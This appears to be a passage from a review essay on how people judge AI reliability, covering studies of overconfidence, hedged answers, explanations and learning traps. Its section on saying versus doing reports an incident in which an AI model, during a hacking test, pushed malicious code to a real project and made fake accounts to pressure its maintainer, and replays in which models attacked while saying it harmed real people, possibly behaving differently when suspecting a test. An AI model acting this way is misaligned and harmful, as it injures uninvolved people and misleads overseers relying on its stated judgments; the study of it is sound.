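Vafa and colleagues scored eight language models at several such thresholds. A model scored well if people had high confidence in it on the questions it got right and low confidence on the ones it got wrong, with wrong answers weighted by α. GPT-4, the most capable of the eight, came first at the 50% threshold with 0.569, and the much smaller Alpaca came last with 0.466. At 99%, Alpaca came first with 0.392 and GPT-4 came last with 0.379. The researchers conclude that larger models can induce false confidence. GPT-4 gives more right answers, so a person is more likely to have just seen one, which raises her expectations even for the questions it gets wrong.

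The gap at the 99% threshold is only 0.013, and it is based on 500 sampled pairs of questions and on beliefs that BERT predicted rather than beliefs people reported. A more modest conclusion still seems safe, which is that GPT-4's greater ability didn't help people recognise its errors. At that threshold, nearly all the weight is on questions the model got wrong, so scores of 0.38 to 0.39 mean that people would have given either model about a 60% chance of answering those questions correctly.

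All eight models are long out of date. Newer tests measure the reliability of current systems, not what people believe about them, so they address only half of the result. In the test of easy questions by Kelly and colleagues, Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 percentage points behind OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on single tries, but 29.4 points behind when all sixteen answers to a family of similar questions had to be right. Small error rates add up quickly, so a system that is right 99% of the time, with independent errors, gets sixteen answers in a row right only 85% of the time.

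*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) reports that reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, have improved more in accuracy than in reliability, and that smaller models are often at least as consistent as larger ones. These findings do not show whether people have learned since 2024 to allow for this unreliability.

### Whether people see one ability or several

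A user of system B would have avoided trouble if she had judged its arithmetic and its two kinds of calculus separately. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* investigated whether people make such distinctions. Its item response model resembles the ability model of Dreyfuss and Raux, with the chance of success depending on the solver's ability a minus the problem's difficulty d. A common version is

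chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − d))

The chance of a correct answer is 50% when ability equals difficulty, 73% when ability is one unit higher, and 88% when it is two units higher. Testers normally use the formula in reverse, to estimate abilities and difficulties from scores. The researchers also applied it to people's guesses about another test-taker's scores, to estimate how able people believed that test-taker to be.

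In January 2023, 203 online workers each answered 16 sets of 12 trivia questions, on the history of art, video games, cities and mathematics. After each set, they estimated their own score and that of a partner, who was either another person or an AI system. Two-thirds of the workers then learned both actual scores. By design, the AI systems were about as accurate as the human partners in each topic, so any difference in how participants judged the two came from their beliefs about AI.

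Without feedback, participants thought an AI would score 3.0 points more than they did, and another person would score 0.8 points more. With feedback, their estimates changed quickly over the first four to six sets and slowly after that. By the end, they still rated the more accurate AI partners about 0.6 points above equally accurate humans.

A model that allowed each partner a separate ability for each topic predicted participants' later estimates better than one that gave each partner a single ability. This was true for both human and AI partners, so people do notice strengths and weaknesses. But participants thought an AI's abilities in different topics were much more closely correlated than a person's, even after feedback that showed no such difference.

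This belief made some estimates worse. After one round with the less accurate AI partners, participants lowered their estimates in all four topics by similar amounts, even though their estimates for mathematics and video games were already too low. After four rounds, their estimates for each topic were still too close to the partner's overall average, so they underrated the partner in its best topics and overrated it in its worst.

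These results seem to conflict with the sparse updating that Vafa and colleagues found, but the amount of evidence may explain the difference. A score on twelve questions is stronger evidence about a system than one answer is. The participants also judged the same partner sixteen times, while the survey respondents judged an unnamed model from a single answer. A reader who doesn't change her mind about an assistant's arithmetic after it makes one mistake about a sitcom might well change it after ten such mistakes.

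The study also complicates the case for human projection. In the group without feedback, participants who thought they had done badly on a set of questions expected other people to have done badly too, but their expectations of the AI hardly changed. However, a person's own score is only a rough guide to how hard they think the questions are for people in general. The study also covered only trivia, and the AI systems were weak by today's standards.

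### Which error boundaries people can learn

Judging each topic separately helps only if the system's errors follow a pattern that people can detect. Bansal and colleagues studied this with an AI that gave yes-or-no advice, such as whether a product was defective. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* summarises their findings as showing that people formed a picture of how the AI behaved, but that it got weaker as the boundary between the AI's correct and incorrect answers became more complex and more random.

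The more features a rule about an AI's errors can involve, the more possible rules there are. Suppose each product has ten yes-or-no features, such as being red or being large. There are 20 possible rules of the form "the AI is wrong about red products", one for each value of each feature. There are 180 rules that combine two features ("red and large") and 960 that combine three. A few errors may be enough to pick out one rule from 20, but many more rules will fit those errors if the true one could involve three features. If the errors are random, there is no rule to find, and people can learn only how often they happen.

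Bansal and colleagues measured people's task performance, not their beliefs, so their evidence that people failed to learn the complex boundaries is indirect. Someone may know a boundary and still make mistakes.

*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) reports a related experiment with a tool that draws diagrams from written instructions. The 577 participants watched the tool attempt ten diagrams in order of difficulty. It made one, three or five errors, either all on the simplest diagrams or all on the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves, knowing they would get $0.50 if it produced the right diagram.

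Their average bid was $0.27 after one error, $0.24 after three and $0.21 after five. The researchers had expected errors on easy diagrams to put people off more than errors on hard ones, but the average bids were $0.23 and $0.25 respectively, not a significant difference. They suggest that the two patterns were equally easy to see. On this view, people will accept an error boundary in a strange place as long as they can tell where it is, as they do with a calculator that can multiply but can't read. The experiment didn't test this explanation, because it included no pattern that was hard to see.

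The bids also varied less than the evidence did. A risk-neutral participant who expected the tool to keep succeeding at the rate she had just seen would have bid up to $0.45 after one error and up to $0.25 after five, a difference of 20 cents. The actual difference was 6 cents. Participants had to write the tool's instructions, so some of their caution may have reflected doubts about their own ability.

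Many errors in current systems are of the kinds that Bansal and colleagues found hard for people to learn. Kelly and colleagues found that a model's failure on one question only weakly predicted failure on nearly identical questions. Among the twelve best models, when a family of four similar questions contained any failure, the failures were confined to one question in 61% to 85% of cases. Across all the models, roughly half of the shortfall in reliability came from questions that a model failed on all six tries, and half from questions that it failed only sometimes. The inconsistent failures look random to a user, and the consistent ones can depend on details she would never think to check. For example, 15 of 18 models failed the same variant of one spatial puzzle, while failures on the other three variants were rare.

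Broader patterns are easier to learn. On the original version of each question, the models averaged 98% in mathematics and rule-following and 83% in vision, whereas people did best at vision. A user could therefore learn to be careful with the models' answers about pictures, though she couldn't predict which pictures they would get wrong.

*The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) examined how far models' errors are incoherent, meaning that they vary between attempts instead of repeating. As models improved, their errors became less incoherent on easy tasks but tended to become more incoherent on hard ones. If that continues, users may find it easier to learn which simple tasks a system gets wrong, and harder to learn which difficult ones it gets wrong.

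### Carrying beliefs from one task to the next

People often use one assistant for several unrelated tasks in the same conversation. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) tested whether people's impression of an assistant on one task affects what they expect from it on the next. In the experiment, 240 adults in the United States did ten rounds of each of three tasks with a simulated AI assistant. Its scripted answers were right 30% of the time when checking grammar, 60% when planning a day trip and 90% when answering questions about pictures. The researchers varied the task order so that each task came first, second and third equally often.

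In each round, participants either gave their own answer or let the AI answer. They then saw the AI's answer and the correct one, and rated from 0 to 100 how likely the AI was to be right next time. They also gave the same kind of estimate before each task began.

Participants whose belief was 10 points higher at the end of one task began the next 3 to 4 points higher, depending on the statistical method. If one person finishes at 80 and another at 40, they will start the next task about 12 to 17 points apart, although neither has seen the AI attempt it.

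Part of this relationship could come from people who are optimistic about everything. People with more general trust in automation did start with higher expectations, by about 8 points for each point on a five-point trust scale. But when the analysis left out participants' stated beliefs, the AI's actual accuracy on one task also predicted what they expected on the next. Optimism can't easily explain that, because the researchers chose the order of the tasks. Once the analysis included beliefs, the AI's accuracy made no further difference, which suggests that accuracy affects later expectations through the impression people form.

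Biswas and colleagues treat any carry-over between tasks as irrational, because the AI's accuracy on one task in their experiment did not predict its accuracy on another. But participants couldn't know that. With real systems, a model that is good at one thing is often good at others, so someone who started afresh with each task would be ignoring useful evidence. The mistake is to carry over too much, and the experiment can't show how much is too much outside its scripted conditions.

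Participants also learned slowly within each task. The researchers compared their changes of belief with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence. In this setting, the rule gives

change in belief = (outcome − current belief) / (n₀ + t)

The outcome is 100 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong, and t is the number of rounds so far. n₀ is how firmly the person held her starting belief, measured in imagined earlier observations. Suppose she starts at 60 with n₀ = 9, and the AI gets the first round wrong. She should move by (0 − 60) / 10 = −6 points, to 54. On average, participants moved about half as far as the rule required, so she would stop at about 57.

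Before each task, participants predicted what they would believe after one right answer and after one wrong one, and n₀ was estimated from these predictions. Participants changed their minds about half as much as their predictions implied. Many of the predictions were inconsistent, and the main analysis used only 3,430 changes of belief, but looser rules for including data gave almost the same result.

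Slow learning makes carry-over last longer. Suppose a user's good experience with pictures leads her to start the grammar task at 80, again with n₀ = 9, and the AI then gets three of ten sentences right. By Bayes' rule, she should end at about 54. If she learned at half that speed, she would end at about 66, more than twice the AI's real success rate.

### From what a system says to what it does

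In all of these studies, people used some of a system's results to predict other, similar results. With an AI agent, they may also use its statements to predict its actions. Before giving an agent access to her files, a user might ask it whether deleting any without permission would be wrong. If it answers yes, she concludes that it won't delete any without permission. She would have some reason to draw the same conclusion about a colleague, and she would draw it.

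An incident in July 2026 let researchers check how far this inference holds. The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, was testing the hacking skills of Anthropic's model Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, with internet access on and the usual safeguards against hacking switched off. In 9 of 43 runs, it took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it.

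In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed this case in a simulation. On long tasks, the model works from a summary of its work so far. The researchers stopped it just before it submitted the code and inserted up to 16 pieces of information into the summary. Each piece suggested or stated that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test, or that the model was on the real internet. The researchers then either let the model continue or asked it directly about the maintainer and the limits of the test.

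With about four pieces of evidence added, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. With all 16 added, it still attacked in every run. The evidence changed its answers but not its conduct, so a user who relied on the answers would have made the wrong prediction every time.

A direct order worked much better than evidence. When the researchers also added a section to the summary telling the model not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

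Six of the seven models in this part of the study, including two from OpenAI, often attacked in situations where they said an attack would harm real people. The result depends partly on how the question was worded. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three models showed a clear gap between their answers and their conduct.

One possible explanation is that a direct question makes a model consider the harm, but the subject may never come up during a long task. Depending on the model, only 11% to 57% of the runs that ended in an attack contained any explicit written reasoning about harm to real people or systems. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that the training meant to make Mythos 5 behave well may carry over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks, though they lacked the information about its training needed to test this.

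The replays covered one unusual scenario, in which the models were hacking with their safeguards off, so they provide little evidence of how often an assistant's words and actions differ in ordinary use. They also didn't measure how often people rely on what an assistant says. But they give users a reason to prefer evidence of what an agent has done to its account of what it would do.

Even a system's behaviour can mislead people if it acts differently when it suspects a test. Claude Opus 5.5, the only one of the seven models without the gap, never attacked in these replays. Järviniemi and colleagues think this may be partly because it more often mentioned in its reasoning that someone might be testing its alignment (whether it acts as its makers intend).

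## How people become certain of what they believe

A person can become more certain of a belief about an AI system without changing the belief. Her predictions stay the same, but she stops looking for evidence. *Learning with certainty in childhood* (Baer and Kidd, 2022) reviews research showing that learners seek more information when they feel uncertain and keep their existing beliefs when they feel certain. For example, three-year-old children, chimpanzees and rhesus monkeys check inside a tube for a hidden object less often if they saw someone put it there.

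This habit saves effort. A translator who is sure that an assistant handles legal Spanish well can stop looking up its terms and spend the time on something else. If she is wrong, though, she may be in a learning trap, where a false belief survives because it keeps her from collecting the evidence that would correct it. So it matters whether her certainty is well founded, and Baer and Kidd point out that people can't tell from the feeling of certainty itself how they came to know something.

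### Certainty in an ideal learner

An ideal learner keeps track of every hypothesis that could explain what she has seen, and her certainty depends on how many still fit. A standard measure of her uncertainty is entropy. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the probabilities she gives to the hypotheses, then

entropy = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …)

If a person is considering eight equally likely hypotheses, the entropy is 3 bits. If each new piece of evidence rules out half of those left, the entropy falls to 2, then 1, then 0, when only one hypothesis remains and the person can be certain.

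An ideal learner also becomes less likely to change its mind as evidence accumulates. Under Bayes' rule, a single failure should change a user's estimate of an assistant's reliability much less after a hundred results than after two. Reluctance to change one's mind is therefore reasonable if it increases with the evidence.

### What predicted people's certainty

*Certainty Is Primarily Determined by Past Performance During Concept Learning* (Martí, Mollica and colleagues, 2018) tested whether people's certainty follows this ideal. People in the experiments learned a made-up word, so applying the results to AI is an extrapolation.

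In the first experiment, 552 online participants tried to work out what "daxxy" meant. Each saw 24 pictures of shapes that varied in colour, shape and size. A hidden rule determined which ones were daxxy. The ten possible rules ranged from simple ones, such as "red" or "red and small", to complicated combinations of all three features. On each trial, participants said whether the picture was daxxy, learned whether they were right, and then reported whether they were certain what the word meant.

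The researchers compared predictors of certainty from a computer model of an ideal learner, such as its entropy over the possible rules, with predictors from participants' own performance, such as how many answers they had got right so far. The best predictor was a participant's accuracy on the last five trials, which explained 58% of the variance in average certainty. The researchers had expected the ideal learner's entropy over the rules to be a natural measure of certainty, but it was an especially poor predictor. The same model predicted participants' accuracy reasonably well, so people learned roughly as an ideal learner would, but their certainty came mainly from how well they had been doing.

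The ideal learner's best measure was its uncertainty about which objects were daxxy, as opposed to which rule made them so. This measure explained more of the variance in the averages than recent accuracy did, but it had less influence once the researchers accounted for differences between participants and between rules. Performance measures also have a built-in advantage because they reflect how attentive each participant was, while the ideal learner's measures depend only on the pictures.

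The second experiment removed the feedback. Another 577 participants saw eight labelled pictures at once, said whether they were certain of the rule, and then labelled the same pictures from memory. The number they got right was again the best predictor of their certainty. Martí and colleagues take this as further evidence that people judge by their own performance. But these participants reported their certainty before they labelled anything, so they can't have based it on their results. A simpler reading is that people who had grasped the rule felt more certain.

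In the third experiment, 536 participants did the original task but reported after each answer whether they were certain it was right. Recent accuracy, now including the current answer, explained 70% of the variance in their certainty, and the best ideal-learner measure explained 61%. Certainty about single answers followed actual accuracy more closely than certainty about the rule had.

Certainty is still of some use as a sign of what people have learned. In the first experiment, average certainty was high only for rules that most participants had learned. But it also tended to rise for rules on which accuracy never got above 50%, the level expected from guessing. *Certainty and the Source of Misinformed Beliefs*, a dissertation reporting seven experiments on topics including word meanings and pseudoscience, similarly found that people judge their certainty by rules of thumb, which leaves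 them open to false beliefs.

### How a streak can make someone sure of a wrong rule

Recent success is a poor guide when a wrong rule happens to get the recent cases right. In this invented run, the hidden rule for "daxxy" is "red and small", but after three wrong guesses the learner decides that it means "red". The eight possible objects can be sorted into daxxy and not daxxy in 2⁸ = 256 ways, and each new object rules out half of those that remain.

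| Trial | Object | Her answer | Truth | Right in last five | Sortings that still fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Small green square | Yes | No | – | 128 |
| 2 | Large red triangle | Yes | No | – | 64 |
| 3 | Small red square | No | Yes | – | 32 |
| 4 | Large green triangle | No | No | – | 16 |
| 5 | Small red triangle | Yes | Yes | 2 | 8 |
| 6 | Small green triangle | No | No | 3 | 4 |
| 7 | Large green square | No | No | 4 | 2 |
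| 8 | Small red square | Yes | Yes | 5 | 2 |

By trial 8 she has five right answers in a row and feels sure the rule is "red". An ideal learner would also be nearly certain by then, unsure only about the large red square, but would have ruled out "red" on trial 2 because of the large red triangle. She has forgotten that triangle or didn't connect it with her rule, and no large red object has come up since. If the objects appeared at random, a run of five with no large red one would happen about 24% of the time.

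Martí and colleagues didn't arrange such streaks, so their results show only that certainty and recent accuracy are correlated. If recent accuracy increases certainty, and does so with AI too, a few good answers could make a user much too sure of an assistant. Suppose she starts out treating every success rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely, and the assistant then answers five questions correctly. By Bayes' rule, she should put the chance of a sixth correct answer at 6/7, or about 86%, and the chance that the assistant's true success rate is below 90% at 53%.

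She is also worse off than the participants, who learned the truth after every trial. People often don't find out whether an assistant's answer was right. If they count every plausible answer as a success, their streaks of success will look longer than they are.

### Whether an answer closes the question

Some researchers argued in 2023 that false information from AI is especially hard to correct because people give new evidence less weight once they feel certain. People ask questions when they are uncertain, which is when they are easiest to influence. A chat assistant gives them a fluent answer, and people form stronger beliefs when a source seems confident and knowledgeable. The answer removes their uncertainty even if it is wrong, and they become less curious. If the developer then fixes the fault, people who already have the wrong answer may go on believing it and pass it on to others.

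This argument applies more directly to beliefs that people get from an AI, such as whether two medicines are safe to take together, than to their beliefs about the AI itself. Few users ask how reliable an assistant is on medicines and get an answer that settles the matter. They form an impression while trying to do something else, and each further use can give them new evidence, even if they aren't looking for it. In the trivia study described earlier, people's estimates of their AI partners changed quickly at first and slowly later. An ideal learner's estimates would also slow down, so this pattern doesn't necessarily mean that people had become less open to new evidence.

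The two kinds of belief are connected, however. A user who accepts a wrong answer about the medicines will presumably also count it as a success for the assistant. She then has a false belief about medicine and slightly too much confidence in the assistant, which gives her less reason to check its next answer.

### What hedged answers change

The argument also assumed that language models never express uncertainty, which is no longer true. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But…*, note that search engines built on language models already hedged some of their answers, though earlier research had found that models' expressions of confidence were a poor guide to their accuracy.

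Kim and colleagues asked 404 people to answer eight yes-or-no medical questions, using any resources they liked. Most of them also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which was wrong on half the questions. One group saw these answers without hedges. In two other groups, half the answers began with a hedge, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but…") or in general terms ("It's not clear, but…"). The researchers chose at random which answers to hedge, so hedging was unrelated to whether an answer was right.

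| Questions answered correctly | No AI | AI, no hedges | AI, general hedges | AI, first-person hedges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 74% | 64% | 68% | 73% |
| When the AI was right | 78% | 89% | 89% | 90% |
| When the AI was wrong | 65% | 33% | 40% | 48% |

First-person hedges made people more accurate overall. General hedges had a smaller effect that wasn't statistically significant. Most of the improvement from first-person hedges came on questions the AI got wrong, but people who saw these hedges still did much worse on those questions than people who had no AI.

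In the study, AI answers also seemed to reduce independent searching without ending all checking. Participants without the AI said they had based their answer partly on their own internet search about 93% of the time, compared with 19% for those who saw unhedged AI answers. But the AI's answers included links, which many participants said they used, and people with the AI spent longer on each question. Hedging seemed to restore some of the independent searching. Within the first-person group, people did their own search for 34% of the hedged answers and 23% of the others.

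Hedges did less to change people's beliefs about the system. Participants who saw first-person hedges were less willing to use it in future, but they rated it about as trustworthy as the group that saw no hedges did. All three groups thought they understood fairly well what the system's answers were based on and when those answers might be wrong, with average ratings of about 4 out of 5. Yet when the system was wrong, the group that saw no hedges got only a third of the questions right.

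### Judging an answer by its explanation

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured how well people can tell whether a particular answer from a language model is right. Each participant saw 40 questions with a model's answers and explanations, and estimated the probability that each answer was correct. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice exam questions, and a version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions.

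The researchers used a standard measure of calibration. It groups judgements by how confident people were, finds the gap between average confidence and actual accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. For example, suppose a user is 90% confident in sixty answers, of which 36 are right, and 60% confident in forty others, of which 20 are right. The gaps are 0.3 and 0.1, so her calibration error is

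0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.22

In the GPT-3.5 experiments the error was about 0.29, mainly because people overestimated the model's accuracy. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about a topic did no better than those who didn't. These figures probably exaggerate the problem in everyday use, since the researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models had low confidence. GPT-3.5 answered only 55% of the selected questions correctly, which made its accuracy easy to overestimate.

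Participants were also bad at telling right answers from wrong ones, which is a separate skill from calibration. Someone who gives every answer a 55% chance is perfectly calibrated for a system that is right 55% of the time, but she can't tell which answers to check. Given one right and one wrong answer, participants would have been more confident in the right one about 59% or 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The probabilities that the models assigned to their own answers would have been higher for the right one 75% to 78% of the time. The models therefore contained information about their likely errors that their explanations didn't convey.

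Longer explanations made people more confident in a model's answers but no better at judging whether those answers were correct. In a second experiment, GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words and its short ones had a median of 34. A third version gave only the answer and a statement of how sure the model was. People were most confident with the long explanations and least confident with no explanation. Steyvers and colleagues suggest that people were using length as a cue to accuracy instead of examining the content of the explanations.

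Words such as "I am not sure" lowered people's confidence, as they had in the medical study. The wording didn't depend on the model's internal confidence, but the researchers could pick out the cases where the two happened to match. In those cases, people's estimates were better calibrated and they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Their own answers to the exam questions didn't improve, because most of them didn't know enough to replace a doubtful answer with a better one. Hedges can make people's certainty more accurate if the hedges reflect the model's real chance of being wrong.

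### The illusion of explanatory depth

People can also be too sure that they understand the system as a whole. One form of this is the illusion of explanatory depth, the tendency to think one understands how something works in more detail than one does. Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil first demonstrated it with everyday objects. As *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes, their participants rated their understanding of 48 things, such as zips and can openers, on a seven-point scale. They then wrote step-by-step explanations of how four of them work, answered a question that required understanding the mechanism, read an expert's explanation, and rated themselves again. Their ratings fell. People overestimated their understanding of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta.

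People probably become certain of their beliefs about a system partly because they mistake knowing how to use it for knowing how it works. In an example from *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing*, someone pairing a phone with a speaker asks "How does this work?" and wants instructions, not an account of radio waves. It's also hard to say what a complete explanation of a complex system would contain, so people don't notice what is missing from theirs. Someone who gets usable emails from an AI assistant every day could easily feel that she understands it, though she couldn't say when it is likely to invent a fact. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* predicts that such illusions will grow as AI makes answers easier to get, because people tend to feel that they know what they can easily look up.

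Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, looked for the illusion in people who used explanations of an AI system that predicted how likely borrowers were to default on a loan. Participants saw 16 loan requests at a time, with colours showing how much each fact about the borrower had raised or lowered the predicted risk. They could load more requests or invent their own. At several points, they rated their understanding of the system from 1 to 7. Forty people took part under supervision by video call, and 107 took part online unsupervised.

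| Average self-rated understanding | Supervised | Online |
|---|---|---|
| After seeing predictions without explanations | – | 4.33 |
| After exploring the explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| After writing down how the system works | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| After trying to predict its output | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| After seeing their test results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

Participants got fewer than three of the eight prediction questions right on average, compared with just under two for random guessing. They had learned something, but less than they thought. The supervised group lost confidence when they had to put their understanding into words. The online group spent less time on this and stayed confident until they saw their results. Chromik and colleagues suggest that explaining a system to themselves shows people the gaps in their understanding only if they put in enough effort.

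The study is good evidence that people overestimated their understanding, but weaker evidence that the explanations caused this. The online participants already rated their understanding at 4.33 before seeing any explanations, which raised the rating by only 0.42, and no group took the same test without them. The system was also far simpler than a chat assistant, since it used only seven facts about each borrower. Still, a rise in how well people feel they understand a system is poor evidence that they understand it.

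### Ratings that rise with use

Most of these studies lasted a single session, but *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) followed 992 people who discussed relationships with a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. The researchers, who work at Google DeepMind, tested what happens when a chatbot tailors its advice to the user. One version kept no information between sessions, another had summaries of earlier conversations, and a third had a summary of the person's answers to a questionnaire.

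Participants rated the chatbot as more competent over successive sessions, whichever version they used. Ratings rose by an average of 0.14 points per session, or a little over half a point from the first day to the fifth. Participants also came to find the chatbot more useful and feel closer to it, but they didn't find its responses any more appropriate on the fifth day than on the first.

These ratings can't show whether people's beliefs became more accurate. Relationship advice can't be checked against correct answers, and the researchers didn't measure its quality. Participants may have grown overconfident, or they may have started with too low an opinion and corrected it. The version without memory couldn't learn about its users between days, so its higher ratings don't reflect better knowledge of them. However, each day had a different topic, and participants may have become better at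 getting useful advice. The analysis also left out the roughly 10% of participants who dropped out after the first session, who may have been less impressed.

The researchers also did not ask how certain people were of their ratings. Perceived competence rose even though the responses seemed no more appropriate, but familiarity alone need not explain the rise. Five good conversations are better evidence of competence than one, so an ideal learner who started out doubtful would also have raised her rating.

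## How selective experience keeps false beliefs in place

Someone who feels sure what an AI system can do stops checking. If she then uses it only for tasks she expects it to do well, she gets selective feedback, meaning that she learns the outcomes only of the options she tries. More experience of this kind can leave a false belief unchanged.

### Kind and wicked learning environments

The psychologist Robin Hogarth distinguished kind learning environments, in which experience teaches people the truth, from wicked ones, in which it misleads them. In a kind environment, feedback is quick and accurate, and the cases people learn from resemble the ones they will face later. A tennis player sees at once where each serve lands. In a wicked environment, feedback is late, distorted or missing, or the cases people have seen aren't typical. A manager who hires ten of fifty applicants learns how those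 ten perform, but not how the other forty would have.

One of Hogarth's examples is a physician in early twentieth-century New York who was famous for spotting typhoid before any symptoms appeared. He examined patients by feeling their tongues and didn't wash his hands in between, so he infected them and made his own predictions come true.

A chat assistant can be a kind or a wicked learning environment, depending on the task. A programmer knows within seconds if its code doesn't run, but if the code runs with a security hole, she may find out months later or never. Users can also make the physician's mistake. Someone who thinks an assistant is useless for legal questions may type a careless four-word question and get a poor answer that seems to confirm the belief.

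### How avoidance preserves a bad first impression

In 2001, Jerker Denrell and James March described the hot stove effect, named after Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove lid once and never sat on any stove lid again, even a cold one. After a bad experience, people avoid whatever caused it, so they miss the experiences that would correct their impression. *The Attentional Learning Trap and How to Avoid It* (Rich and Gureckis, 2015) gives the example of a weekly lecture series that is usually good. Someone whose first lecture happens to be dull may not come back, and so keep believing the series is dull. If the series is usually dull, someone who happens to hear the one good talk will come back and soon learn the truth.

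So bad impressions tend to last longer than good ones, even if people reason equally well from both. Lee, Li and colleagues (2023) make a similar point in *Learning traps lead to change blindness in dynamic environments*, using the example of a café where a trainee happens to make a customer's first coffee. Staying away would be right if the café's coffee really were bad, and the customer can't know that it isn't.

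The effect is less dependable in practice than its simple logic suggests. Rich and Gureckis note that researchers have found it surprisingly hard to produce in the laboratory when people deal with a single option whose results vary by chance. It is much easier to produce when options have several features and people have to work out which ones matter.

### The learning-trap experiments

Rich and Gureckis (2018), in *The limits of learning*, tested how easily people fall into learning traps of this second kind. In their main task, participants played beekeepers who saw one cartoon bee at a time and chose whether to approach or avoid it. The bees varied in four features, such as having two legs or six and stripes or spots. Two of these features determined which bees were dangerous, so a bee might be dangerous only if it had both spots and antennae. Participants earned 1 point for approaching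 a friendly bee, lost 3 for approaching a dangerous one, and earned nothing for avoiding a bee.

One group learned what a bee was like only if they approached it. The other group found out whether or not they approached it, which psychologists call full feedback. *How does social learning affect stable false beliefs?* (Budiono, Hartley and Gureckis, 2024) reports that only about 20% of learners in the original study found the full rule, while about 45% settled on a rule that used just one of the two relevant features, such as "avoid spotted bees". Learners who do this never get stung and are typically convinced that they have mastered the task. *Can losses help attenuate learning traps?* (Li, Gureckis and Hayes, 2021) reports that most people learned the full rule when they had full feedback.

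FORRT's replication database entry, *The limits of learning*, lists two successful replications of the study. In one, the gap between the two feedback groups was 0.46 standard deviations, compared with 0.60 in the original.

The 2015 paper used a computer model of category learning to test whether the group with selective feedback fell into the trap simply because it had less information. The model gradually shifts its attention to whichever features have predicted outcomes. It fell into the trap when it got feedback only on the bees it approached, but not when it got the same amount of feedback on randomly chosen bees. The trap also disappeared when the researchers switched off the shifting of attention. In the model, the trap therefore depended on which bees went unseen, rather than how many, together with the shift of attention away from features that no longer seemed to matter.

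The same paper reports an early experiment with 101 people. Those with selective feedback thought about 36% of the bees were dangerous, while those with full feedback thought 28% were. The true figure was 25%. The difference just missed statistical significance, but it fits the idea that people who avoid things come to see the world as worse than it is.

### Why the wrong rule survives

Pedro Bordalo uses a simpler version of the task in his 2025 conference slides, *Discussion of "Limits of Learning"*. A person decides whether to open packages that differ in colour and shape. Opening a blue square loses 1, opening any other package earns 1, and leaving a package closed earns 0. Suppose the other colour is red, the other shape is a circle, and the packages come in sets of four, one of each kind.

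| Package | Open everything | Avoid all blue | Full rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red circle | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Red square | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Blue circle | +1 | 0 | +1 |
| Blue square | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 2 | 2 | 3 |

Suppose she opens a red circle and gains 1, then opens a blue square and loses 1. The colour, the shape, or the combination could have caused the loss. She guesses that it was the colour and stops opening blue packages. Every package she opens after that gains her 1. Only the blue circle could prove her wrong, and she never opens it. After twenty sets she has opened forty packages and won forty times, which would make people who judge by recent success feel certain.

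She could correct her belief by opening one blue circle, but the surer she is that they are bad, the less worthwhile that is by her own estimate. If she thinks there is a 10% chance that blue circles are good, opening one has an expected value of 0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 1 = −0.8. If it turns out well, she gains 1 for every blue circle she meets afterwards, so with n of them still to come the expected benefit is 0.1 × n. The test is worthwhile if n is more than 8. If she puts the chance at only 1%, n has to be more than 98.

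In the bee task, people lost 3 points for a mistake instead of 1. Approaching everything therefore earned nothing overall, while a one-feature rule earned 2 points per set. That big improvement over having no rule may be part of why people settle for a one-feature rule.

### An assistant that fails only on long legal documents

Suppose an assistant does everything well except for long legal documents. A shop owner first sees it fail when it mangles a summary of a forty-page lease. She decides that it is bad at law and stops asking it legal questions, including short ones it would have answered correctly. Her brother has the same experience with his own lease, but he decides that it can't handle long documents. He keeps asking it short legal questions but doesn't use it for long market reports. Both now see only good answers, so each keeps a mistaken belief about where the assistant fails.

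Researchers have tested the first two steps of this explanation with AI systems. People do become more reluctant to use a system after bad results. For example, parents who had seen absurd failures became less likely to choose the parenting chatbot Dewey. People also generalise too broadly, as when players in the trivia study rated an AI partner lower in all four topics after one weak round.

The third step, in which avoidance protects the false belief, is mostly inferred from studies of how people learn about bees and packages rather than AI. In the 60-round delegation experiment, people saw only the results of the solver they picked, and some settled on a poor policy. But the experiment compared two ways of presenting the AI, not two kinds of feedback, so it can't show how much selective feedback contributed to those poor policies. Some failures to learn from experience also don't involve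 a trap. The word-guessing players who learned nothing measurable from five extra rounds couldn't avoid any words, so their own choices didn't keep evidence from them.

Traps could be weaker or stronger with real assistants than with the bees. They could be weaker because the shop owner can test her belief easily and at little risk, by asking a short legal question to which she already knows the answer. They could be stronger because she has no assurance that a better rule exists, whereas participants in the bee experiments were typically told that the features could predict which bees were dangerous. The two features that matter are also hard for her to pick out from the dozens that don't.

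### Early losses and narrow attention

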